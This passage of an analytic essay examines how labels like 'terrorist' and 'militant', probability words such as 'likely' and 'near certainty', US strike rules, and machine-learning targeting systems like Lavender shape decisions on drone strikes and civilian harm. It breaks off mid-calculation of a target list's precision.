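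Opinion polls use labels too. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, collected some typical questions in Good Authority. NBC News and the Wall Street Journal asked about killing "suspected members of Al Qaeda and other terrorists", and the Economist and YouGov asked about "high-level terrorism suspects". Neither question mentioned harm to bystanders or the chance of hitting the wrong person. People may support strikes on terrorists and still worry about both risks. In a 2015 Pew poll cited in OpenGlobalRights' *No, Americans don’t support airstrikes that kill civilians*, 58 per cent approved of drone strikes on "extremists", but 80 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that strikes might endanger innocent civilians.

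### Kreps's experiment

In March 2014, Kreps tested whether the wording of such polls inflated support. She asked Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, whether they supported drone strikes. Her 3×3 design varied what they were told about the people killed and about legal authority. The information about the people killed either cast doubt on who counted as a terrorist, mentioned civilian casualties or was left out. The information about legal authority either raised doubts under domestic law, raised doubts under international law or was left out.

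One group read that the government's definition of a terrorist included people who "appear to behave in similar ways as terrorists", for example by meeting community elders, but who might not be confirmed terrorists. Another group read that strikes "have often caused a number of civilian casualties". Support for drone strikes was about 52 per cent in the control group, 29 per cent in the group that read about the definition, and 27 per cent in the group that read about casualties. Doubts about legal authority had no statistically significant effect.

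Support fell by 23 points, but the experiment can't show that it depends on the label "terrorist". Both texts ended by warning that there might be "more civilian deaths than are actually reported", so respondents who read that the definition was too broad also read about hidden civilian deaths, and either could have changed their minds.

Just Security's *Casualties and Polls* criticises the experiment for other reasons. Kreps had weighted her sample to be 59 per cent Democratic and 25 per cent Republican, when Pew's figures for 2014 were 48 and 39 per cent. The weighting is a bigger problem for the 52 per cent figure than for the falls in support, because random assignment gave each text to similar people. A better objection is that the wording was one-sided. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism had counted at most two civilian deaths in 25 strikes in Pakistan in 2014, yet no version told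 respondents that strikes rarely killed civilians. The results show that doubts reduce support, but not how much people would support strikes if they knew the whole record.

The same critic thought "individuals", the word Kreps's text used for the targets, was misleading. It leaves out the accusation that most polls included. Whether the word is neutral or misleading depends on how often the government's accusation was right, which can't be determined from the official counts because they are disputed.

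A later experiment comes closer to isolating doubt about the label. In 2022, researchers surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany about a planned strike on al-Qaeda bases in Yemen. Some read that the targets behaved like terrorists but "may not be confirmed terrorists", with no sentence about unreported deaths. They supported the strike less than people who read about it without that doubt (d = 0.23). A sentence about past civilian casualties reduced support by a similar amount (d = 0.27). Both effects are small, and in one of the two Italian samples the doubt about the targets made no significant difference.

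### Softer and harsher words

Kreps changed what respondents knew about the targets, while Utych (2021), in *Human or not?*, came closer to changing only the wording. In March 2014, 288 students at a university in the southern United States rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Each student saw either the softer or the plainer version of all three.

| Softer wording | Plainer wording | Average agreement (softer, plainer) |
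|---|---|---|
| The US should do "whatever it takes to capture al-Qaeda leaders" | The same, "even if this leads to the death of civilians" | 4.59, 3.62 |
| The US should do everything possible to minimise "the elimination of non-combatant targets" | The same, but "the killing of foreign civilians" | 5.54, 5.95 |
| The US does not do enough to minimise "collateral damage" | The same, but "civilian casualties" | 4.58, 4.63 |

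The first pair produced by far the largest difference, but its softer version leaves out the deaths altogether. This is emphasis framing, and students who had to think about dead civilians had a good reason to answer differently. The second pair is closer to a pure change of wording. After Utych adjusted for party and ideology, its gap was 0.28 points, which was not significant at the usual threshold. "Collateral damage" made no difference to agreement, perhaps because the phrase had been familiar since the 1991 Gulf War and students knew what it meant. If so, a euphemism may lose its effect once its meaning is widely known.

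In a second experiment that summer, Utych tested dehumanising language, one of Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement. White American adults read a short speech in favour of military intervention against terrorists. One version referred to catching "these criminals", and the other to hunting "these wolves" and "exterminating the threat". The dehumanising version raised support for intervention by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale. It also raised agreement that the military should kill known terrorists instead of capturing and trying them, by 0.28 points.

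These results come from 623 of the 1,106 participants, because Utych excluded those who clicked through the speech in under ten seconds or found it hard to believe. When he included everyone, the effects were smaller. The harsher speech didn't make people angrier or more disgusted, though both feelings were already strong in the two groups. Participants may have thought so badly of terrorists that calling them wolves added little.

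### "Terrorist", "shooter" and "man"

The label "terrorist" seems to have a larger effect when people know little else about the person. Baele, Sterck and colleagues (2017), in *What Does the “Terrorist” Label Really Do?*, gave 481 people a press article about a street shooting. The versions differed only in whether they called the attacker a "terrorist", a "shooter" or an "Islamist". "Terrorist" and "Islamist" had very strong effects on how threatened participants felt and on which security policies they preferred.

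Feltz and Cokely (2014), in *The terror of ‘terrorists’*, used material based on real news reports and asked more directly about force. Calling a group "terrorists" made people more likely to consider violence against it permissible. It also made them less willing to negotiate with the group or to understand its grievances, and they saw the group as less rational. This could matter for targeting, because a reviewer who assumes a man can't be reasoned with may dismiss arrest or surrender too early. But permitting violence against a group is a much less specific judgment than approving a missile strike on one of its members.

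In a 2022 survey of 2,005 Jewish Israelis, researchers described non-violent Palestinian actions, such as legal petitions, with or without the word "terrorism". The word mainly changed the views of people in the political centre. Respondents on the right already judged the actions harshly, so it had less effect on them.

Evidence on "military-age male" is less direct. In *Imperfect Victims?*, Kreft and Agerberg (2023) had 1,280 Americans read about a rebel attack on a town the war hadn't previously reached. The rebels massacred about 370 civilians in one scenario and abducted them in the other. Half of the respondents read that most of the victims were "men", and half that most were "women". Respondents were substantially less likely to consider the victims innocent bystanders when most were men, even though both reports called the victims civilians and gave no sign that any had fought.

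Kreft and Agerberg found the same suspicion in a separate experiment about the war in Syria. They told some of 1,294 Americans that men made up 88.6 per cent of the civilian dead. Respondents had first guessed 57 per cent on average. Those told the true figure were less likely to see the dead as innocent bystanders (d = 0.40) and slightly less willing to increase aid (d = 0.13).

Some respondents may have reasoned that men are more likely to fight, so a count of civilians could include some fighters. That justifies a little doubt about a tally from a long war, but is a weak reason to doubt that people killed in a market square were civilians. Neither experiment asked about drone strikes or used the phrase "military-age male", which adds a military association to the word "man". But the results suggest that the word "civilian" influences ordinary readers less when it describes men than when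 it describes women, so a nomination that mentions "three adult males nearby" may cause less concern than one that mentions "three women".

### Labels compared with deaths, law and success

Civilian deaths have the most consistent effect on support. Just Security's *Social Science Data on Public Reactions to Drone Strikes and Civilian Casualties* summarises experiments by the political scientist James Walsh. In these experiments, the prospect of mission failure, American military deaths and foreign civilian deaths all reduced support for drone strikes, and foreign civilian deaths seemed to reduce it most.

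Walsh also found that describing a weapon as precise can backfire. He told respondents about a planned strike on militants in Pakistan with weapons of high, moderate or low precision, then gave the strike the same outcome in every version. People who had expected precision felt more regret and sympathy for the victims' families, and were less satisfied with the strike. The description had apparently raised the standard by which they judged the result.

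Legal criticism has a smaller effect, which depends on what the critic objects to. In September 2013, Kreps and the political scientist Geoffrey Wallace surveyed about 2,000 American adults. Some read criticism from the United Nations or Human Rights Watch, and others read a defence from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. OpenGlobalRights reports that approval was 6 to 8 percentage points lower when a critic said that strikes violated another country's sovereignty or did too little to protect civilians, and about half that much lower when the critic said that strikes didn't work. The government's arguments made little difference.

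This seems to conflict with Kreps's 2014 experiment, in which doubts about legal authority had no significant effect. One explanation is that the 2013 critics were named organisations making an accusation, while respondents in 2014 read only that strikes "may be" illegal. Naming the critics could also help explain why concern about civilians lowered support by 6 to 8 points in 2013 but by 25 in 2014, when respondents read about casualties as fact. People can discount an accusation from Human Rights Watch if they distrust the organisation. The samples also differed, so this is only a guess.

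The order of these effects may also vary by country. *Chaplains and the legitimacy of drone warfare* (Lushenko and Carter, 2025) describes a comparison in which French respondents preferred internationally approved strikes regardless of the risk to civilians. Americans rated strikes without outside oversight as most legitimate, but oversight mattered to them once civilians died.

In Lushenko's 2021 survey, 555 Americans rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, the moral legitimacy of a drone strike that killed a terrorist and one civilian. Ratings were nearly one point higher when the attacking country was described as using drones only as a battlefield tactic and letting its allies approve strikes than when it was described as acting alone. But respondents who generally favoured using force abroad rated the strike well over a point higher than those who didn't, a larger gap than any the wording produced.

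All of these studies measure survey answers, and real deaths may change opinion less. Utych cites earlier research on the 1991 Gulf War, when most Americans said civilian casualties were unacceptable but didn't react to incidents in which civilians died. In 2015, after a US drone strike in Pakistan killed two hostages, an American and an Italian, an AP-GfK poll found that 13 per cent of the public opposed the use of drones.

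### What else does "militant" tell people?

Suppose a survey finds that 65 per cent of people approve a strike on "a militant" and 45 per cent approve the same strike on "a man". Respondents may assume that the militant is guilty or dangerous, or that nobody would call him a militant without good intelligence about him. They would then be judging two different strikes, so the 20-point gap needn't come from the connotations of "militant".

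An experimenter can attribute the gap to the label alone only if changing the label does not change what respondents believe about anything else that affects their answer. Survey researchers call this condition information equivalence. Random assignment makes the two groups similar before they read the text, but the text can still give them different beliefs.

One remedy is to state the facts that people would otherwise infer from the label. Suppose both versions add that analysts see a 70 per cent chance that the man takes part in attacks, and approval is then 57 per cent for "militant" and 53 per cent for "man". Most of the original gap would have come from beliefs about his role. The remaining four points could come from the label's connotation or from other beliefs that the experimenter didn't fix, such as beliefs about how soon he might attack.

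The survey in Italy, Poland and Germany adapted experiments from Walsh and Schulzke's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, which had compared public support for drone strikes and for other kinds of attack. The original text about drones included an assurance that no American troops would be at risk, so people could have preferred drones because of either the weapon or the safety of the troops.

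Researchers in Europe separated the effect of using drones from the effect of removing risk to military personnel. One group read that paratroopers would attack the al-Qaeda bases, a second that drones would, and a third that drones would and that no military personnel "would be placed at risk". Respondents then rated, from 1 to 7, their support for the attack and how likely it was to kill members of their own country's forces.

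| Version | Support | Perceived likelihood of own military deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Paratroopers | 3.77 | 5.07 |
| Drones | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| Drones, with the assurance | 4.06 | 3.46 |

The word "drones" alone lowered the expected risk to troops by about a point, so respondents inferred that troops would be safer without being told. The assurance lowered expected risk by another half a point but hardly changed support. At least in these three countries, being more convinced that troops would be safe added little to support for drones.

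The remedy only partly worked. People who had just read that no personnel would be at risk still gave an average answer between "somewhat unlikely" and "neither likely nor unlikely" when asked how likely it was that any would die. Some probably didn't believe the assurance, or missed it. Similarly, Lushenko's survey stated as fact that the strike killed a terrorist who had been planning an attack, yet one respondent worried that "they may have had the wrong person".

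An experiment on "militant" would therefore also have to measure what respondents believed about the man's guilt, the danger he posed and the quality of the intelligence. Utych made one such check and found that the speech about wolves didn't make people more afraid than the speech about criminals. For the street shooting, "terrorist" might imply a political motive or accomplices still at large. A reader who infers this may have good reason to feel more threatened and want stronger security measures.

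### From respondents to reviewers

A trained reviewer has the file, knows the law and decides on one target, while most survey respondents read a few sentences and give an opinion about a policy. The respondents most like trained reviewers are the 283 US Army chaplains whom Lushenko and Carter surveyed in February 2024. Chaplains study the law of war and advise commanders on the moral use of force, though they don't approve strikes.

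Lushenko and Carter surveyed chaplains, varying where the strikes took place and how strictly the rules limited civilian casualties. Chaplains rated strikes as about 20 per cent less legal than a control group did when the strikes took place outside a UN-sanctioned war zone with US troops on the ground, even under the stricter casualty rule. Legal authority had made no significant difference to Kreps's respondents. Training may have taught the chaplains to consider a fact that the public overlooks, although the two surveys differed in many other ways. If so, researchers can't assume that an effect measured in the public will be the same size in reviewers. Every version of the chaplains' text called the targets "terrorists", so the survey doesn't show whether training protects anyone from a label's influence.

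The chaplains' answers also show why measuring attitudes is a poor substitute for measuring decisions. They sometimes rated strikes as legitimate but supported them less, because they thought the strikes would do more harm than good. A reviewer could likewise think badly of a "militant" and still reject the nomination because the evidence is weak or a school is nearby.

A survey about support also can't show whether a label makes people worse at choosing targets. Shooting the man with the phone in Taylor's experiment was clearly a mistake, but whether someone should support drone strikes has no such clear answer. If the label "terrorist" raises support by ten points, the extra supporters might be responding properly to a real threat or approving strikes they should oppose.

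Like the experiments on euphemisms, the surveys are most relevant to reviewers who see little more than the label. These reviewers may make the same guesses about guilt and danger as the respondents. But they also know that the label came from an analyst or a program with a track record, which could make their guesses more accurate than the public's or only more confident.

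## How do words such as "likely" and "near certainty" affect the decision?

Words such as "likely" are meant to show how far a reviewer should trust a category label, but analysts and their readers often attach very different probabilities to the same word. The written rules for strikes use similar words to set how sure officials must be. How strict a standard of "near certainty" is depends on what officials must be nearly certain about.

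### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff had assumed much lower odds.

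Kent then put the same question to the colleagues who had approved the wording with him. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalls being more disturbed that the writers had misunderstood each other than that their readers had misunderstood them. The members of a targeting team could likewise agree to call a claim "likely" but have different probabilities in mind.

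Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that tied five phrases to odds, with "probable" meaning 75 per cent, give or take about 12. Some analysts adopted it, others laughed, and those he called the "poets" objected that it gave language a bogus precision. Kent gave up on a fixed vocabulary. Other trades also used these words differently. Interpreters of aerial photographs, for example, used "possible" roughly where Kent would have written "probable", and "probable" where he would have written "almost certain". A target folder that combined their judgments with an analyst's could therefore contain the same word in two senses.

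### What "likely" means now

US intelligence agencies now have an official scale for words such as "likely" in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which ODNI published as *Analytic Standards* (2015). The director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. The table compares the scale with how people typically understand the same words, using averages from Mosteller and Youtz's 1990 review of earlier studies.

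| Word | Official range | Typical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 8% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 16% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 69% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 85% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 86% |

Suppose a commander receives ten nominations like the invented one, each for a different man described as a "likely" member of the rocket unit. If the analysts follow the scale and judge well, between 5.5 and 8 of the identifications will be right on average, and between 2 and 4.5 will be wrong. The ten entries would read the same whether the average number of wrong identifications was 2 or 4.5.

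This range can include the point at which the decision should change. Suppose the commander considers killing a man who isn't in the unit twice as bad as leaving a member free. Leaving aside the strike's other consequences, attacking is better than waiting only if the chance of membership is more than twice the chance of a mistake, or above 67 per cent. The commander should therefore wait at 60 per cent and attack at 75 per cent. An analyst would write "likely" for either figure, so the commander couldn't tell from the word which one the analyst meant.

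Each of the three links in the original nomination was "likely", but the chance that all three were true was 51 per cent, which is only a "roughly even chance" on the official scale.

ODNI also requires analysts to distinguish likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that a claim is true, while confidence depends on the quality and quantity of the evidence and on how well the analyst understands the subject. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The invented nomination similarly mixes the two by entering "likely" in a field called "Confidence".

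The strength of the evidence behind an estimate affects whether waiting is worthwhile. One analyst might arrive at an estimate of 60 per cent after months of surveillance, and another after a single informant's report. A few more days of watching could change the second estimate a great deal but would probably add little to the first. Stating a confidence level helps only if the analyst also gives the reasons for it. The National Intelligence University lists the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes among those that used confidence language without explaining it.

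### Does a printed scale help?

In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, an old survey that the CIA published alongside Kent's essay, Wark found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

The official scale doesn't remove the problem, because some of its ranges conflict with ordinary usage. Suppose a nomination describes harm to civilians as "unlikely". A commander who takes this to mean 16 per cent expects such harm in about one strike in six. An analyst following the scale could have meant anything up to 45 per cent, or almost one in two. Here the mismatch makes the strike look safer than the analyst believes it is.

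In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built scales for words such as "likely" from evidence about what people take each term to mean. People understood these scales better than the ones that the US National Intelligence Council, British Defence Intelligence and the UN's climate panel were using. The research measured understanding, so it doesn't show how much a better scale would change decisions about strikes.

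The scale also works only if analysts use it. Someone who has written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments reported in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the official framework. Analysts wrote "likely" and "unlikely" all the time, but not as terms with set ranges. They did much of their most useful work in emails and phone calls, where nobody looks up a seven-point scale. Target nominations are more standardised than phone calls, so software could print the range beside the word every time. That would help only if the person who chose the word, or the language model that now chooses it in some cases, had applied the same range.

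### "A small chance he is a civilian"

Suppose an analyst believes there is a 20 per cent chance that a man is a civilian. The analyst could write that there is "a small chance he is a civilian" or that he is "probably not a civilian". Both are true, but the first directs attention to the possibility of a mistake, and the second to the likelihood that the man is a lawful target. Psychologists call this property of probability words "directionality".

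Kent noted in a footnote that calling a 30 per cent chance of something important "improbable" follows the chart but sounds more dismissive than the writer intends. He also reminded readers that "unlikely" still left about a one-in-four chance that Fidel Castro would try to shoot down an American spy plane. These are an experienced analyst's observations, and he didn't test how readers reacted.

The two sentences about the man resemble equivalence framing, but they are too vague for a clean test, since "a small chance" could mean 5 per cent to one reader and 20 per cent to another. Readers may also infer from the first sentence that the analyst is worried about a mistake. An experiment would have to give the same number in both versions and rule out that inference.

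### Numbers instead of words

Stating the probability as a number would tell the commander what the analyst meant. The usual objection is that numbers make guesses look scientific, which could make commanders too willing to act. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with members of the public and 407 national security officials on advanced military courses. Most of the officials were US officers at about the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel.

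Participants read about proposed operations, with the risks given either in words or as percentages. They then rated their support for acting and for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale. One group of 199 officials considered a mission to rescue hostages from the Islamic State. Contrary to what the objection predicts, average support for the mission was higher with words (5.33) than with numbers (4.52), and support for waiting was lower (3.14 versus 4.11).

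Another group of 208 officials considered three operations, including a drone strike. Stating probabilities as numbers lowered their support for the strike by 0.08 points, which was not significant, compared with a highly significant 0.35 points among the public. The officials' result is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the public's, so it is weak evidence that numbers make no difference to experienced officials. There was no sign in either group that numbers increased support for the strike.

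The reason numbers made people cautious about the rescue is less clear. The version with words described harm to civilians as "possible, though unlikely", while the version with numbers gave it a "35 percent chance". The researchers treated these as equal because they had divided the range from 0 to 100 per cent into seven equal parts. But people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16 per cent, so participants who saw the number may have thought the danger was twice as great as those who saw the words did. The wording also shifted the emphasis from harm probably not happening to the chance that it might. Either difference could explain some of the caution, even if numbers have no general effect. For a commander, the practical result is much the same, because the words would have led them to underestimate the risk.

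Writing numbers caused more trouble than reading them. In a second experiment, participants estimated the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. The researchers scored each estimate by the square of its distance from the truth, which penalised confident mistakes far more than hesitant ones. Officials who answered in percentages scored 14 per cent worse than those who chose from seven phrases, because they gave more extreme answers. Other ways of converting the phrases into numbers reduced the gap to between 6 and 11 per cent. The difference was not significant among officials who scored better than the median.

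An inexperienced analyst who has to give a percentage may write 95 when 80 would be right. Training seems to help. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments.

Working analysts may also express too little confidence. Mandel and Alan Barnes compared a large number of real intelligence estimates with what happened and found that the analysts had been underconfident overall. If the same were true of nominations, fewer of the ten "likely" identifications would be wrong than the 2 to 4.5 expected from the label. But those analysts were not naming targets, and people who must produce hundreds of nominations may have less time to question each one.

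### What must officials be certain about?

A strike raises at least three questions: whether the man is a lawful target, whether he is at the place to be attacked, and whether the strike will hurt anyone else. A rule can require "near certainty" about one of these and much less certainty about another.

In the invented nomination, officials can be nearly certain that the man is at the warehouse if a drone has followed him there. But the chance that he belongs to the rocket unit may still be only 51 per cent.

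Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* explains that "reasonable certainty" has a longer history in military practice than "near certainty". It is the standard in the US definition of positive identification, and Israel cited it for choosing targets during the 2014 war in Gaza. The confidence it requires depends on the circumstances rather than on a fixed probability. A commander with weeks to watch a man far from any battlefield should be much surer than a soldier under fire, and for that commander "reasonable" may come close to certain. "Near certainty" came into US rules as a policy that presidents could change, and it had no settled meaning.

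The rules have changed with each administration. They mainly cover counterterrorism strikes outside recognised war zones.

| Rules | Certainty about the target | Certainty that no civilians will be hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | Near certainty that a lawful target is present | Near certainty |
| Trump, 2017 | Reportedly, reasonable certainty that the target is present | Near certainty, with exceptions |
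| Biden, 2022 | Near certainty that the person belongs to an approved group | Near certainty, with exceptions |
| Trump, 2025 | Looser, but no standard reported | No standard reported |

The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), including their "near certainty" standard, didn't apply in "areas of active hostilities". Officials could therefore exempt more places by extending that label, without redefining "near certainty". In 2017, the Trump administration applied the label to three parts of Yemen, and Just Security's *Targeting Yemen and the Repeal of Obama Constraints* reports that this enabled a dramatic increase in air strikes there.

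Later that year, Trump replaced the rules. Human Rights Watch (2017) warned that the reported change from "near" to "reasonable" certainty about the target's presence made unlawful deaths more likely. The relevant words are blacked out in the released text, the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). The legible part still requires near certainty that non-combatants will not be harmed, but allows "variations". According to Middle East Eye, officials often used these variations and required only "reasonable certainty" that a strike would not harm civilian men.

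A rule requiring near certainty that no civilians will die protects only the people whom officials recognise as civilians. If officials presume that an unidentified man is a fighter, as in the old practice of counting military-age males as combatants, they can satisfy the rule and still kill him.

In 2022, the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* addressed part of this problem by requiring near certainty that the person belonged to a terrorist group, which is the most doubtful claim in the invented nomination. A 51 per cent chance clearly fails that test. But the president could approve exceptions, and Just Security's *Assessing Biden's New Policy Framework for Counterterrorism Direct Action* notes that it remained unclear what "near certainty" meant in practice. A strike in Somalia under the standard had reportedly caused an unanticipated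 casualty.

A single strike that harms civilians doesn't show that officials broke the "near certainty" rule. If the phrase meant 95 per cent, the lowest value for "nearly certain" on the intelligence agencies' scale, 5 strikes in 100 could harm civilians even if every estimate were sound. If officials also had to be 95 per cent sure of the target, and the two kinds of error were independent, about 10 strikes in 100 would fail in at least one way. The published strike rules don't set a percentage, so nobody can use the number of failures to check whether officials are following them.

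In February 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a directive that loosened the limits on strikes and gave commanders more freedom to choose targets. A senior defence official told CBS News that the lower threshold could weaken terrorist groups faster but also raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths. In October 2025, Representative Jacobs described the standard for the boat strikes as a connection to a listed group or an affiliate, which is a much weaker requirement than near certainty of membership.

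A rule can also require specific evidence instead of a degree of certainty. According to CBS News, the procedures for Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012 required two independent forms of intelligence confirming that a person belonged to an approved group, and no contradictory intelligence. A reviewer can check whether a file contains two sources more easily than whether a colleague feels nearly certain, though both sources can still be wrong.

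### Did "near certainty" save lives in Pakistan?

In *Double Standards*, Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021) credit the near-certainty standard with about 12 fewer civilian deaths a month in Pakistan, or two fewer per strike. They applied regression discontinuity to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's records of CIA strikes. They fitted one trend line to the months before the standard took effect and another to the months after, then measured the gap between the lines at the changeover. If nothing else changed abruptly at that moment, the standard is the best explanation for the gap.

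Civilian deaths fell from 607 in 263 strikes before July 2011 (about 2.3 per strike) to 90 in 167 strikes afterwards (about 0.5 per strike), according to the researchers' summary. These strikes add up to 430, although the paper elsewhere gives the total as 351. Neither the number of strikes per month nor the number of combatants killed changed suddenly in July 2011, which makes it less likely that civilian deaths fell simply because the CIA was attacking less often.

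The choice of July 2011 is the main weakness. Obama announced the standard in May 2013, but former officials told the researchers that it had taken effect 18 to 30 months earlier. The researchers then searched the casualty data for the month when the trend broke and chose July 2011. Choosing a date partly because deaths fell then makes the analysis more likely to find a fall at that date.

The estimates are also imprecise. With the most cautious calculation, the p-values were 0.07 for the monthly fall and 0.10 for the fall per strike, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. With four years of data on each side, the p-values rose to 0.14 and 0.23, and the estimated fall per strike was only about one death. When the researchers examined individual strikes instead of monthly totals, they found no significant break.

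Other changes could have contributed. Drones and their cameras were improving, and the most dangerous targets may already have been dead, which would have left the CIA under less pressure to take risks. The researchers had no suitable comparison country to separate these causes. Their estimate that the standard prevented 320 civilian deaths comes from a simulation that assigns the death tolls of earlier strikes to later ones, so it assumes that nothing else would have reduced civilian deaths.

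Becker and Shane concluded in May 2012 that Obama's instruction had changed the programme little, which is also hard to reconcile with a sharp change in 2011. The Bureau's own figures for civilian deaths could be too low if press reports repeated officials' labels.

Even if the standard did save lives, the phrase "near certainty" probably wasn't solely responsible. Raman and colleagues describe other changes that came with it: officials increasingly had to identify a person instead of relying on suspicious behaviour, commanders paid more attention to estimates of civilian harm, and lawyers and policy officials added reviews. The study is therefore moderate evidence that a demanding standard backed by such checks reduces civilian deaths, but it gives little reason to expect the same from adding the words "near certainty" to a nomination.

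### Are numbers falsely precise?

Many intelligence professionals dislike percentages. A 2007 US estimate on Iran said that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend", and in 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to use them. The concern is reasonable, because an analyst who writes "73 per cent" about a man seen entering a warehouse probably couldn't explain why the figure isn't 68.

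Replacing the number 73 with "likely" hides how strong the judgment was without making it any better founded. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, examined 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world events and found that rounding them to the broad categories that such words represent made them less accurate. The forecasters' finer distinctions therefore contained information, even though the events were uncertain and the estimates subjective.

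Forecasters in a tournament eventually learn whether they were right, which helps them to improve. Analysts who name targets often don't find out, especially if officials record every unidentified dead man as an enemy. So the objection is stronger for nominations than for forecasts, and stronger still for a classifier's score, which may look like a probability without being one. An honest entry could give a range, such as 40 to 65 per cent, with the reasons for it. A range is less precise than a single number but gives the commander far more information than "likely", and it shows that the man may well not be a member.

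Numbers also make disagreement visible. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that he was in the compound at 60 per cent and other analysts put it at 40 per cent, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). On today's scale, the deputy director would have written "likely" and the other analysts "unlikely", which sounds like a flat contradiction. President Obama ordered the raid knowing that the odds were close to even. He later called it "a 55-45 situation" and acknowledged that nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there.

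## What does a classifier learn when it is trained to find "militants"?

A classifier trained to find militants learns to find people who resemble those someone has already called militants. The meaning of its score therefore depends on how the people who prepared the training examples used the word "militant", even though the score may look more exact than an analyst's "likely".

### From examples to a list

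A classifier is software that sorts cases into classes. In supervised classification, developers collect examples, label each one, and run an algorithm to search for a rule that reproduces the labels, rather than writing the rule themselves.

Suppose analysts have labelled 1,000 people "militant" and 9,000 "not militant". The militants are the positive class, meaning the cases the classifier should detect. The developers describe each person by features, which are facts a computer can store as numbers. Here there are two: how many chat groups the person shares with a known militant (g), and how often the person changed phones in the past year (p). The algorithm adjusts the weight of each feature until most people labelled "militant" score high and most of the others score low. It might settle on this rule:

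z = −5 + 2g + 0.5p

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

A man who shares one group and has changed phones four times scores 0.27. Someone then chooses a threshold, say 0.70, and the software lists everyone above it. If bombing drives the man from his home and he changes phones four more times, his score rises to 0.73 and the software adds him to the list, though he has done nothing more for any armed group.

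The weights are invented, but Human Rights Watch (2024) found both features in a 2021 book on military AI by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Family ties can also count. The Jerusalem Post suggests that software used in Lebanon could have flagged a man named Turmus because one of his sons was a Hezbollah fighter and another was injured when the group's pagers exploded. Those facts might be a reason to look into him, but they are about his sons rather than him.

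None of these steps refers to the law of war. A classifier with a perfect test result would reproduce the analysts' labels, including any that mistook a clerk for a fighter. A former Israeli military official described the idea to The Washington Post in December 2024 as AI trained "to imitate the work of the targeting officer". If the officers apply the legal membership test carefully, imitating them could be useful, since software doesn't get tired or angry. But the software also copies the officers' bad habits and applies them to far more people than the officers could have reviewed.

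No database lists everyone with a lasting combat role, so developers usually have to use a proxy label, a recorded fact that stands in for what they want to know. They might have records of who was named in captured files, who draws a salary from the armed group, or whom an analyst once suspected. If the rule is "on the payroll", the group's accountant is a correct example of a militant, and the classifier will learn to find people who use their phones as accountants do.

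Some labels will also be wrong by the developers' own rule, a problem called label noise. Scattered mistakes do limited damage. If 100 of the 1,000 "militants" are people picked by accident from the whole population, they have little in common and add no strong pattern. But suppose all 100 are ambulance drivers. They share night journeys and calls from places that have just been bombed, and the algorithm can treat both as signs of a militant.

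### Known members and everyone else

Armed forces rarely have a reliable list of people who are not militants. In February 2023, Unit 8200's head of AI described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that does not need one. According to Human Rights Watch, it uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers compare known members with a large group of people whose status is unknown. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or another system built on the same technology.

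The method can work if the known members are a random sample of all members. Say that analysts know one member in five. Then, among people with any given pattern of features, there are five times as many members as known members:

share who are members = share who are known members ÷ proportion of all members that analysts know

If 8 per cent of the people with some pattern are known members, and analysts assume they know 20 per cent of all members, the estimated share of members in that group is 0.08 ÷ 0.2, or 40 per cent. But nobody can be sure how many members remain undiscovered. If analysts actually know half of all members, the correct figure is 0.08 ÷ 0.5, or 16 per cent.

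The assumption of a random sample is also doubtful. People come to the attention of intelligence agencies because they are senior, careless with their phones or close to an informant. In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the investigation that revealed the system, a senior officer called B. recalls that Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior Hamas operatives before the war and didn't know who they were. If the known members were mostly commanders, the software had to find foot soldiers by their resemblance to commanders. But a commander who makes many calls and moves around a lot may resemble a police chief more than a foot soldier.

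Human Rights Watch objects that the method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" and is inadequate for identifying lawful targets. That seems too harsh if analysts use the scores only to decide whom to investigate, because guesses that are right more often than chance save them time, but it is fair if nobody investigates afterwards. The training data can't show whether a flagged person of unknown status is a member or was flagged by mistake.

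### How accurate is a list of 36,700 people?

In a hypothetical population of one million, 30,000 people meet a narrow definition of "militant", such as belonging to a fighting unit. The system finds 90 per cent of them, or 27,000, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 970,000, or 9,700. It therefore lists 36,700 people, of whom 74 per cent (27,000 ÷ 36,700) are correctly listed. This share is called the list's precision.

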